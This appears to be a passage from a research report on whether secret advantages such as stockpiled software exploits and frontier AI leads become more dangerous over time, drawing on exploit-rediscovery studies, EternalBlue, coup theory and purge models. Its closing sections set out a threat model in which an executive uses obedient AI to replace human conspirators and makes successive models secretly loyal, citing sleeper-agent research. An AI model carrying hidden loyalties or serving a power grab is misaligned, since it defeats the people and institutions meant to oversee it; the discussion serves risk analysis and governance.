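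If the risk is constant, a mean life of 6.9 years implies a yearly risk of 13.5% (1 − e^(−1/6.9)), more than double that median. This is probably partly because the stockpile included flaws in abandoned software, which the survival estimate left out, and partly because a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. The higher figure is the better guide for someone planning to keep an exploit for several years.

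Herr, Schneier and Morris found more rediscovery in *Taking Stock*, a 2017 Harvard study. They examined more than 2,600 flaws that people had reported to software makers and counted how many a second party had independently reported. The rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. The first version of the study had put Chrome and Firefox about three percentage points higher because it counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person as rediscoveries.

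The studies measured different things:

| | RAND | Harvard |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | Those behind a private group's exploits | Those reported to software makers |
| What counted as rediscovery | The flaw became publicly known | A second party reported it |
| Period | One year | Any time in the records |
| Main result | 5.7% | 12.7% |

People who report software flaws often search the same popular programs with similar automatic tools, so they should find the same flaws as each other more often than groups that build exploits, which tend to look elsewhere and work by hand. A difference between the two groups' rediscovery rates therefore doesn't mean that either rate is wrong.

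In the Harvard data for Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Once someone reports a flaw, the software's maker starts repairing it, and after the repair there is little left for a second person to find. A flaw that a government keeps secret stays open to discovery for years, so the Harvard figure doesn't mean that the danger to a secret exploit falls after its first month.

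A flaw's age can also matter less than how many people are examining the software. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish company independently found it within days of each other.

*Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (Clary, 2017) points out two gaps in the RAND data. The data show when a flaw became public, not when a rival intelligence agency secretly found it, and they don't measure theft. A rival with different targets might seldom find the same flaws, in which case the 5.7% figure would overstate the risk of a rival finding one. Theft adds to the risk that an owner loses exclusive use of an exploit. The RAND study would still have counted the exploit as secret, whether a rival had found it or someone had stolen it.

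### When to use an exploit and when to wait

Suppose a government can get into a rival's computers through a flaw that the rival doesn't know about. Using the exploit may give it away, but the rival may find the flaw anyway while the government waits. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, built a model of this choice from four quantities:

- Persistence, P, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if the holder doesn't use it.
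- Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the holder does use it.
- The stakes, s, are what the holder would gain by using it this year. The holder knows this year's stakes but only the odds of different stakes in future years.
- The threshold, T, is the lowest stakes at which the holder will use it.

A discount factor, w, makes next year's gains count for less than this year's. Write V for the total value of the exploit and G(T) for the average gain when the holder uses it. In any year, one of two things happens. If the stakes reach the threshold, the holder gains G(T) and has a chance S of keeping the exploit. If they don't, the holder gains nothing now and keeps the exploit with chance P. Weighting each case by its probability gives

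V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

Collecting the terms that contain V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) ÷ [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)]

Axelrod and Iliev set the stakes by rolling a die, so that each value from 1 to 6 was equally likely every year. They set w at 0.9 and assumed that using the exploit halves its chance of surviving, so S = P/2. Take P = 0.9 and a threshold of 3. The stakes reach 3 in four years out of six, with an average gain of 4.5, so the value is 3 ÷ (0.19 + 0.27) = 6.52. These are their results for several levels of persistence, with the best policy in bold:

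| Use the exploit when stakes reach | P = 0.2 | P = 0.7 | P = 0.9 | P = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | **3.85** | 5.11 | 5.88 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.72 | **5.27** | 6.32 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.41 | 5.17 | **6.52** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.89 | 4.74 | 6.37 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 2.16 | 3.86 | 5.64 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.20 | 2.37 | 3.88 | 5.71 |

By this equation, the holder should use the exploit when this year's stakes exceed w(P − S)V, the expected future value it gives up by doing so. At P = 0.9 that threshold is 2.6, so the holder should wait for stakes of 3 or more. At P = 0.2 the holder would probably lose the exploit by waiting. The threshold is then only 0.35, and the holder should use the exploit at once.

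The equation does not include the exploit's age, so if persistence stays at 0.9, the threshold is 3 in both the first year and the tenth. A holder that follows the policy has a two-in-three chance of using a working exploit in any year, however old it is. The chance that it has used the exploit at least once rises from 67% after one year to 87% after two and 93% after three, but only because each year is another opportunity to use it.

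An exploit becomes more tempting to use as it ages only if its persistence falls, for instance because the rival is about to replace its software or more people have started looking for flaws in it. A fall in persistence from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the best threshold from 3 to 2 and raises the yearly chance of use from 67% to 83%. If the holder expects persistence to keep falling, saving the exploit is worth less, so the case for using it early is stronger.

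The RAND figures imply fairly high persistence. A yearly loss of 13.5% corresponds to P = 0.87 and a loss of 5.7% to P = 0.94. The model's best threshold is 3 with either figure. These values of P assume that a flaw stops being useful when it becomes public. In practice, many users install patches late, so an exploit stays useful for longer.

Greater stealth, unlike greater persistence, lowers the stakes at which the holder should use the exploit. With persistence (P) at 0.8, the holder should wait for stakes of 3 if stealth is 0.1, but should use the exploit every year if stealth is 0.7, because it will probably still work afterwards.

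Rare but enormous stakes make waiting more attractive. If the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy at P = 0.9 is to wait for stakes of at least 16, which occur in only one year out of three. A holder that does not use an exploit during an ordinary dispute may therefore be saving it for a war.

Axelrod and Iliev compared the model with real decisions. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, depended on four zero-day exploits. If each had a 90% chance of lasting the year, independently of the others, the chance of all four lasting was only 66%. The attackers also regarded the stakes as high, so it made sense to use Stuxnet quickly.

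By the same reasoning, China acted too early in September 2010, when it cut off exports of rare-earth metals to Japan during a dispute over a detained trawler captain. China supplied 97% of the world's exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. If China had not used this leverage, it could probably have kept it for years, and might have needed it for something more important.

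The model has only one holder. A holder that suspected its rival of having the same exploit would also have to consider that the rival might attack first, which could lower the threshold even if the exploit was unlikely to become public.

### Why a stockpile can outlast its exploits

In *A Matter of Time* (2018), the political scientist Max Smeets argues that cyberweapons lose their power to do harm much faster than other weapons, and in a different way. How fast depends on the flaw they exploit, how the attacker gains access, what damage the weapon is meant to do, and how capable the attacker and defender are. Smeets concludes that this short useful life favours great powers, which can afford to keep developing new weapons.

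A government's lead can therefore be much older than most of the exploits in its stockpile. An agency with 100 exploits that loses 13.5% of them a year has to add about 14 a year to stay level. It could do this for 30 years without owning many exploits more than ten years old, so most of what a thief could take would be fairly recent.

Exploits can also fail together. Ablon and Bogart describe how, after Stuxnet was found to use flaws in font handling, many researchers looked for similar flaws and wiped out almost the whole class. If someone owned several font exploits, the persistence of all of them would have fallen at the same time, whether the owner had found them a month or five years earlier.

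### EternalBlue

The NSA used EternalBlue, an exploit against the file-sharing software in Microsoft Windows, for more than five years. Nakashima and Timberg reported in the Washington Post in May 2017 that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The agency kept the exploit because it produced so much intelligence.

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA hacking tools. The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. On May 12, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The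 US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

In June, attackers used EternalBlue again in NotPetya, which began in Ukraine and spread to companies around the world. The White House blamed the Russian military, and US officials estimated the damage at $10 billion. In *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, Herr and Schneier (2017) took the two attacks as a reminder that criminals and hostile states can use the same flaws that a government keeps open for its spies.

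EternalBlue's age explains little of the damage it caused, so it is weak evidence that older secrets cause larger shocks. When WannaCry struck, a patch had been available for 59 days, and the victims were computers whose owners hadn't installed it or that ran versions of Windows too old to receive it. A theft four years earlier might have done as much harm, since even more people then used those old versions. But the extra years gave the thieves more time to steal the exploit, and Microsoft could have been repairing the flaw during those years if the NSA had disclosed it.

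The NSA's warning to Microsoft probably made the exploit's release much less damaging. If the Shadow Brokers had published the exploit before Microsoft knew about the flaw, even careful users would have had no patch to install.

In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese hacking group had been using a version of another NSA tool by March 2016, well before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group may have copied it from an attack it had observed. Clary said this kind of secret loss would not show up in the RAND data.

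The Shadow Brokers leak also gives a small, unreliable sample for estimating how often someone else finds the same flaw. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rate of 20%. Nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stockpile those five represented.

### The sale of Trenchant's exploits

Peter Williams, an Australian, was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops exploits for the US government and its close allies. According to the US Justice Department, Williams stole at least eight components of such exploits between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. The US Treasury later identified the broker as Operation Zero and imposed sanctions on it.

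The broker promised Williams millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, including regular payments for technical support after each sale. Williams received about $1.3 million, and the department put the company's losses at $35 million. TechCrunch reported that during this period Williams oversaw Trenchant's own investigation into a leak. He pleaded guilty in October 2025 and received a prison sentence of more than seven years in February 2026.

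Williams had much more access than an ordinary employee and could influence the search for the culprit, so a model that gives every insider the same small chance of leaking would have left out the main danger. His access and his motive to sell stayed the same over the three years of sales, so each year brought another opportunity, but the sales don't show that the risk in any given year was rising.

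The sales also made nothing public. Microsoft could patch EternalBlue because the NSA knew about the theft and warned the company. When a thief sells quietly to one buyer, the original owner still believes it has a lead, and the buyer gains a private lead too. Both then have a reason not to tell the software's maker about the flaw.

Buyers pay for exclusive access to an exploit. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, cite 2024 offers from the broker Crowdfense that reached $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and $5 million for an Android one. They explain that the price of an exploit depends on its usefulness, its scarcity, the legal risk of trading it, the cost of other ways to reach the same target and whether anyone else has it. Each secret sale of the same exploit makes it less exclusive without the owner noticing.

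### What AI has changed

The RAND and Harvard figures are outdated because they describe a time when finding serious flaws took scarce human skill. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) used a decade of public records to review how language models have changed this work. They found that by October 2025 AI agents could find, confirm and patch flaws in real software without human help.

CVE, the main public catalogue of software flaws, gained 89,749 entries in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count in October 2026 was almost four times January's. Among flaws whose age Lbath and colleagues could determine, reports of severe ones at least ten years old were six to 11 times as frequent from July to October 2026 as in 2025.

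Few of the records include the tool that found the flaw, so the share that credit an AI system, 2.4% to 2.8% in each quarter of 2026, is a minimum. Nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused, but the timing is consistent with AI having contributed. So is the rise in the share of credits that went to first-time finders, from 51% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, which suggests that finding flaws now requires less experience.

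Lbath and colleagues didn't calculate a new rediscovery rate for secret exploits. A rough idea comes from assuming that the risk to a secret exploit rises in proportion to the number of flaws that people report. Starting from RAND's mean life of 6.9 years and using Axelrod and Iliev's stakes from 1 to 6, the effect would be:

| Increase in the risk of discovery | Mean life | Persistence | Best threshold |
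|---|---|---|---|
| None (2002–2016) | 6.9 years | 0.87 | 3 |
| 2.3 times, like all reported flaws | 3.0 years | 0.72 | 2 |
| 6 times, the low figure for old, severe flaws | 14 months | 0.42 | 1 |
| 11 times, the high figure for old, severe flaws | 8 months | 0.20 | 1 |

These are illustrations, and the last two rows are probably too pessimistic for an exploit's owner, because some of the additional reports concern software that few spies care about and researchers may be finding different flaws from those governments hold. But the direction of the change is hard to doubt. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that more searching for flaws would lower persistence, and that holders would then use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes.

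The risk in this example rises because of the date, not the exploit's age. A flaw that an agency found in 2016 and another it found in 2025 both became easier for others to find in 2026. Someone who tracked only the older exploit would see its monthly risk climb in its tenth year and might attribute the increase to age. Comparing it with the newer exploit, whose risk rose in the same year, would correct that mistake.

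Others can now rediscover a flaw before the software's maker has finished repairing it. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed date for making it public. People who report a flaw usually give the maker about 90 days to fix it, on the assumption that nobody else will find it in the meantime. Linux maintainers have stopped assuming this and ask people to treat any flaw they found with a language model as already public. A government that keeps such a flaw secret has even less reason to think that it alone knows about it.

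### Whether repairs are keeping up

When someone else finds a flaw, the holder loses exclusive use of it, but the exploit remains dangerous until users have a patch. Lbath and colleagues found no clear change in how long software makers take to produce one. In a sample of 1,417 reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws and passes them to makers, the median wait for a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The most recent quarter had the highest median yet, 148 days, but it covered only 28 fixes. Chrome's developers were faster, fixing flaws that AI was credited with finding in 16 to 26 days.

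Whether a flaw gets fixed depends heavily on who finds it. Outside maintainers have fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws that people sent them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that select their reports carefully. Three companies, some with early access to restricted models, shipped many times more fixes than before when they used AI on their own code. So AI may shorten the life of an exploit against a major browser while doing much less to protect users of a small open-source program.

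Pesoli and colleagues explain the imbalance by separating the cost of finding a possible flaw from the cost of confirming and fixing it. Suppose AI produces 1,000 possible flaws for $5,000, having a person check each one costs $100, and a tenth turn out to be real. Each real flaw then costs $1,050 to find, $1,000 of it for checking. Making the AI free would lower that cost by less than 5%, and someone would still have to write, test and release the patch.

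*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models what happens when a repair team can't keep up. A team that receives five real flaws a week and can fix 20 could cope with a fourfold increase. If AI made discovery six times faster, 30 would arrive each week, ten more than the team could fix, and the backlog would reach 520 after a year unless undiscovered flaws began to run out. New code keeps adding more, however. Overloaded staff also get worse at picking out the most dangerous flaws, so the harm can grow faster than the backlog.

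In a simulation of 260 connected systems with discovery running eight times faster, Faghani found that doubling repair capacity reduced the risk more than limiting how far an attack could spread, and that doing both reduced it most. The networks were invented, so the results support the general mechanism but not any particular number.

Attackers have not visibly sped up either. Among flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed as exploited within 90 days of their publication, the median delay between publication and listing was two to five days every year from 2022 to 2026. The share listed on or before the day of publication stayed between 24% and 30%. If holders were rushing to use secret exploits before losing them, that share should have risen. But the list includes only flaws that somebody noticed being exploited, so it may omit those used in a well-run spying operation.

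Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations. Defenders may have coped with more flaws without slowing down, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely or in ways that the public records capture. The second possibility is worrying because the AI tools are available. Anthropic found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, built complete browser exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 appeared four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos.

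An agency that stockpiles exploits therefore faces more competition to find each flaw, but can also replace the exploits it loses more cheaply. Its lead could last even if each exploit lasts only months, as long as its AI stays ahead of everyone else's. The same competition threatens other secrets that AI can find, including the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies withheld in December 2026. Software makers can repair an ordinary flaw within a few months of learning about it, so the holder's decision to tell them matters more when others are likely to find the flaw soon.

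## Whether time helps people who would seize power

Military coups are a closer parallel to seizing power than software exploits are, since nobody takes over a country with a single software flaw. In a coup, a small group inside a powerful institution uses the part it controls to take the rest, and it must choose when to act. The political scientists Powell and Thyne define coups as illegal and open attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. *Coups and Regimes* draws on their work to count 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), a rate of about 4%. About half of the attempts succeeded.

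### Battles, elections and coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why so many coups fail, using a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), an attempt counted as a success if it displaced the government for at least a week and the new government was substantively different. By that standard, 238 of the 471 succeeded.

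An older theory treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger and better organised side wins. Singh objects, as Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, that both sides want to rule the country without ruining it in a civil war, so they are reluctant to use much force, and the losers usually surrender or flee. In February 1962, for example, the Turkish colonel Talat Aydemir had the support of crucial units in the capital and at one point seemed about to take the presidential complex, but he backed down when the army's commanders stood by the government.

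Another theory treats a coup as an election among officers, each of whom backs the side they agree with. Singh interviewed officers in Ghana about seven coup attempts between 1967 and 1981, and most said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'.

Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, which the book defines as a situation where "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by the political science site Good Authority). An officer's choice therefore depends on what they expect everyone else to do.

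The Soviet coup of August 1991 failed even though the plotters included the country's top military commanders and had far more force than the supporters of Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the public that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their own soldiers would obey, and they cancelled their attack on the parliament at the last moment.

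### How a broadcast can decide a coup

Suppose an officer gains 10 by backing the winner, loses 20 by backing the loser and gets 0 by staying out. The loss is larger because failed plotters can pay with their lives, as Aydemir did after trying again in 1963. If the officer thinks the coup has a chance p of succeeding, joining is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

This is positive only if p is greater than two thirds.

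Now suppose 100 such officers command equally strong units, and the coup will succeed if 60 of them join. At 8:00 p.m., each officer puts the chance of success at 40%. Joining is worth −8, so nobody joins and the coup is failing. At 8:15, a general falsely announces on national radio that the army has taken power. If each officer now puts the chance at 80%, joining is worth +4, all 100 join, and the coup succeeds. The announcement came true because the officers believed it, although nobody had gained any soldiers or tanks.

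A private message would work less well. Imagine that the coup has a 90% chance of success if the other officers have heard the general's claim, and a 10% chance if they haven't:

| How the officer hears the claim | Chance that the others have heard it too | Chance of success | Value of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private phone call | 50% | 50% | −5 |
| A national broadcast | 95% | 86% | +5.8 |

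An officer hears the same words in a private message or a broadcast, but the broadcast works because it creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone has heard the claim and knows that the others have heard it. This is why plotters go to the radio station, often before they have secured much else. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that Twitter is good at spreading information but "spreads it privately", so it doesn't yet serve the same purpose.

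Opponents can use a broadcast too. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain spoke against a coup on television, wearing his military uniform, and Singh credits the speech with defeating it.

The success rates of different ranks also fit the theory. *The Turkish Military in Politics, and the Attempted Coup of 15-16 July* (Hale, 2018) reports Singh's finding that almost 70% of coups led by generals succeeded, compared with just over 40% of those led by majors and colonels and under 30% of those led by lower ranks. If coups were battles, majors and colonels should do best, because they run the fighting units. Generals' authority and contacts are more useful because they can make the outcome look settled.

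Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found an even wider gap when they sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. In the 477 attempts they examined between 1950 and 2017, officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, and other officers 29% of the time. Gamal Abdel Nasser, an Egyptian colonel, falls into both groups because he was an outsider in the 1952 coup but sat on the ruling council by 1954, when he moved against its leader.

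### What a broadcast cannot do

In July 2016 Turkish plotters seized the state broadcaster and announced that they had taken over. The coup failed within hours. Singh blames poor execution, because the plotters had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement and left CNN Türk on the air long enough for President Erdoğan to appear on it. Orbach argues that no group can silence all its opponents in a country with many channels and phones, and that the crowds that surrounded the tanks mattered more than Singh's theory allows.

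Officers also come to a coup with fixed beliefs, and a broadcast can change their expectations only within the limits of what they find believable. After the bomb plot of July 1944, the conspirators assured other German officers that the whole army was with them. Both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow anyone against Hitler while he was alive, so the assurances lost their force once news spread that he had survived. Japanese officers who rebelled in February 1936 had some chance of winning over undecided generals until the emperor ordered the army to put the revolt down.

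Orbach adds that Singh's list begins in 1950, which leaves out these cases, and that seven of the eight attempts Singh studied closely took place in Ghana. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz suggests that plotters may get to the microphone in the first place because the government is unpopular. These objections weaken the claim that messages decide everything, but not the simpler point that plotters need other people to cooperate, or at least not resist, and that those people watch each other.

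### How a ruler's risk changes with time

*Time and Power in Africa* (Bienen and van de Walle, 1989) found that African leaders became less likely to lose power the longer they ruled, and that time already in power was the best predictor of whether a leader would fall in a given period. If pressure built steadily against anyone who monopolised power, the risk should have risen with time instead. The study counted any loss of power, not only coups.

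Some of this decline must come from weak rulers losing power early, just as the secrets most likely to leak tend to come out early. If half of all new rulers faced a constant 30% risk of losing power each year and the other half a constant 5%, the average risk among those still in power would fall from 17.5% in the first year to 6.1% in the eleventh.

So early departures alone could produce a steep decline. Bienen and van de Walle found that the characteristics of countries and leaders made little difference to the pattern. This counts against the most obvious ways of telling strong rulers from weak ones, but it doesn't rule out differences that are harder to observe, such as a talent for intrigue or loyal relatives in the secret police.

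There are also good reasons to think that individual rulers become more secure over time. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who shares power with allies. The dictator can use the position to gain power at the allies' expense, and the allies can threaten a coup to stop this. That threat is credible in what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the dictator has gained so much power that it no longer is. A ruler who survives the contested period therefore faces a lower risk of a coup by allies afterwards.

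Svolik's dictator gains ground when the allies don't notice in time. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, objects that purges are usually public. Saddam Hussein, for example, announced the names of suspect officers in front of their colleagues. Sudduth wanted to know how a dictator can openly remove rivals without provoking the coup that the purge is meant to prevent, and built a model with two periods:

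1. The dictator chooses how severely to purge the elite, a number c that can be zero or more.
2. The elite can launch a coup at once, with a chance p₁ of success, or wait.
3. If the elite waits, the purge takes effect. The elite's later chance of success, which would have been p₂, falls to p₂ ÷ (1 + c).

The elite will tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves it no worse off than acting now. The largest purge the dictator can carry out without provoking the elite to act is therefore c = p₂/p₁ − 1.

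Say that a coup has a 20% chance of succeeding today but would normally have a 50% chance next year. The dictator can purge up to c = 1.5, which cuts next year's chance to 50% ÷ 2.5 = 20% and so makes the elite's temporary weakness permanent. If a coup already has a 50% chance today, any purge would make waiting worse for the elite than striking now, so it would strike at once. Dictators should therefore purge when the danger is low, even though they need protection most when it is high.

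Sudduth tested this on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The study found that dictators were more likely to remove rivals when those rivals were temporarily less able to mount a coup. This happens just after a dictator has taken power in a coup, when few officers are willing to try another. A dissertation, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, found that failed coups create a similar opportunity to purge rivals.

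These purges make it unlikely that early departures explain the whole decline in risk. To measure how much they explain, researchers would have to compare rulers before and after a purge with similar rulers who left their rivals in place.

Rulers who misjudge when to move against a powerful military commander can be overthrown. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had taken the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken the army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971.

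### Coup-proofing

Purges are one form of coup-proofing, the term James Quinlivan and other scholars use for the ways rulers protect themselves from their own armed forces. Drawing on research by Jonathan Powell, Hale lists three more: rewarding the military with money and privileges, dividing it into parts that distrust each other, and building up paramilitary forces alongside the regular army. Syria had eight coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Assad and then his son Bashar ruled it for the next four decades without losing power to a coup.

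Dividing the armed forces makes Singh's coordination game harder for plotters to win. An officer who can't predict what the presidential guard will do is less likely to think a coup has more than a two-thirds chance of success. *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters who captured the leader were more likely to succeed, and that they were less likely to capture a leader who had created a separate guard unit.

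Time helps only rulers who use it, and some let old problems grow. Hale thinks that the longer a military government stays in power, the greater the risk that middle-ranking officers will turn on their commanders. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024) found that in five of the eight African countries with coups since 2015, the leader had evaded term limits. Those five leaders had been in office for a median of 30 years. These figures leave out long-serving rulers who kept power, so they don't establish that risk rises with tenure. They show that three decades of control can still end in a coup, perhaps because rulers who abolish the legal way to replace them leave opponents with only illegal ones.

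### Plotters choose their moment

Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* (2026) that plotters' choice of when to act explains much of the record of coups. In this account, plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate of coups reflects how plotters weigh risk against reward, not how strong the government is.

In the simplest version, plotters who would gain G from success and lose L from failure should act once their chance of success reaches L ÷ (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, that threshold is one half, so plotters whose chance starts at 30% and rises by two points a month act after ten months. If it rises by five points a month, they act after four. About half of such attempts succeed in both cases, even though the government weakens much faster in the second. If the chance stays at 30%, they never act.

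Capozza says this is why the success rate has stayed near one half while the number of attempts has fallen sharply. Hale believes instead that the share of successes has risen as plotters have learned from experience. On either account, how often people try to overthrow a government is a better sign of whether it is becoming more vulnerable than how often they succeed.

The theory suggests another explanation for the gap between ranks. Officers in the political elite have comfortable positions to lose. If they wait until they have a 76% chance of success, failure must be about three times as bad for them as success is good. For outsiders who act at 29%, success must be more than twice as good as failure is bad. Some of the elite's higher success rate may therefore come from caution rather than from a special ability to manage what other officers believe.

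Capozza also considers officers who would rather stay out. Staying out is safe in Singh's game, but a victorious junta may purge officers who didn't help it. Suppose an officer who stays out loses 15 if the coup succeeds. Joining is then better if 30p − 20 is greater than −15p, which lowers the threshold from 67% to 44%. A reputation for savagery therefore helps the plotters unless, Capozza argues, officers also expect the junta to turn on its own supporters. If an officer who backs a successful coup loses 10 instead of gaining 10, the threshold rises to 80%.

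Time therefore makes a private lead more dangerous only if it improves someone's chances of seizing power. That depends on whether the person already has the capability or still has to get it.

### Insiders who use the capability

An executive or official trying to seize power doesn't have to steal an advanced AI model they already have access to, but other people could still stop them. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or report it. Forethought argues that advanced AI systems could replace many of these people and obey a single leader.

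Waiting is costly for a plot that depends on many human helpers. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of exposing the plot in any month, independently of the others:

| Human helpers | Risk of exposure in one month | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 26.0% | 45.3% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 11.4% |

A conspiracy of fifty people has to act within weeks to avoid exposure, while a group of five can wait several months for a crisis, an election or a better model, and one person can wait for years. An AI that replaces 45 of the fifty conspirators therefore removes most of the protection everyone else used to get from the passage of time.

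Plotters also don't have to persuade an obedient AI system that the coup will succeed, because it has no career to protect and no need to guess what other systems will do. They still have to deal with people outside the plot. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening, and the commanders of those forces have to decide whether to resist. AI could therefore cut the number of active helpers a coup needs from thousands to a handful, while its success would still depend on what thousands of other people expect to happen. Plotters might also use AI to influence those expectations, through propaganda or by breaking into people's communications.

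How many people AI can replace depends on where it is used. A model that runs only on a company's own servers can replace engineers and analysts, but it can't replace soldiers until the army has bought robots or drones controlled by such a model. A three-year lead that stays inside a laboratory brings its holder no closer to commanding troops, but if governments spend those years handing military and administrative work to AI, the number of people needed for a coup may fall every month.

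Forethought describes one route in which a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, some of which are eventually used in military equipment. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. A longer lead gives such a plan more time to work. A rival catching up halfway through would not remove loyalties already built into systems that armies were using, but it might help expose them, because Forethought expects hidden loyalties to be hardest to find when the company is far ahead of the people who check its work.

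Governments can also use the time. Forethought recommends that they buy military AI from several suppliers, that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties, and that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers resembles the way rulers divide their armies into parts that watch each other. Rules like the ones Forethought recommends take years to write and test, so a slow approach to dangerous capabilities is safer than a sudden one, provided governments know what is coming.

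Company staff who might object to misuse of the AI are in the position of the elite in Sudduth's model. An executive could remove them with the least risk when they are briefly unable to resist, such as during a merger, after a failed protest or while AI is taking over their work. By the time they could resist again, the people they relied on may be gone. On this reasoning, the danger comes in short periods, which can occur in the first month of a lead or in its fifth year.

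### Outsiders who take it

Someone outside the company has to get the capability and then use it to gain power. A general who sends troops to a data centre gains control of the building, but may still need engineers, passwords and a steady supply of electricity to run the model. Each engineer then has to decide whether to cooperate. The engineers are in much the same position as the officers in Singh's game, since nobody wants to be the only one who helped a general whose coup failed. A thief who copies the model avoids most of this problem.

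Time can help an outsider at first, because the outsider can learn who has access to the model, recruit one of those people and find weak points in the company's security. But the company can change its security measures, and rivals may match the model before a slow plan is ready.

Time helps insiders more than outsiders. Insiders already have access, they can move to each new model as the company builds it, and they can wait for governments to depend more on AI. Outsiders have to start again whenever the company replaces the model or improves its security. If that is right, the risk that someone takes a lead by force might fall with time while the risk that its holder abuses it rises.

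### Why company staff are not officers

Unlike officers, engineers who join a plot don't bring armed people trained to obey. If they refuse to take part, they can usually resign and find another job, so they should be readier than officers to leave. But resigning doesn't stop a plot if AI can do their work.

Staff may also not know that there is anything to resist. Plotters announce a coup, and officers must pick a side within hours, but an executive who is slowly gaining control of a model has every reason to keep quiet. An employee who notices something odd may stay silent because they can't tell whether colleagues have noticed it too, just as an officer ignores a plotter's private phone call because he can't tell whether other officers will join. The lack of common knowledge that hinders plotters in an ordinary coup would here hinder the people who could stop the executive. Regular reports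 to all staff on who is using the model and for what would give them shared information to start from.

Past coups also affect what people expect. Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* cites Singh's finding that a military that has carried out a successful coup is much more likely to attempt another. In LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, countries that had a coup in the past five years had a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. Of the 29 coups and attempts that the Institute for Advanced Study counted from 2010 onwards, 22 took place in the least developed tier of countries. The leading American AI companies work in a rich country with no record of successful military coups, where most officers would find it absurd if a general announced a coup on the radio, so the success rates of past coups can't be applied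 to them. Anderson argues more generally that game theory is useful only once one understands what a society regards as legitimate.

The figures on rulers' tenure measure how secure rulers are, rather than how safe the public is. When a dictator becomes less likely to lose power, the people living under that dictator may be worse off. If the holder of a private lead became harder to remove each year, a sudden, contested change of power would become less likely, and by that measure the lead would be growing less destabilizing. But outsiders would also become less able to correct what the holder did with the lead.

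## When governments take control of privately held technology

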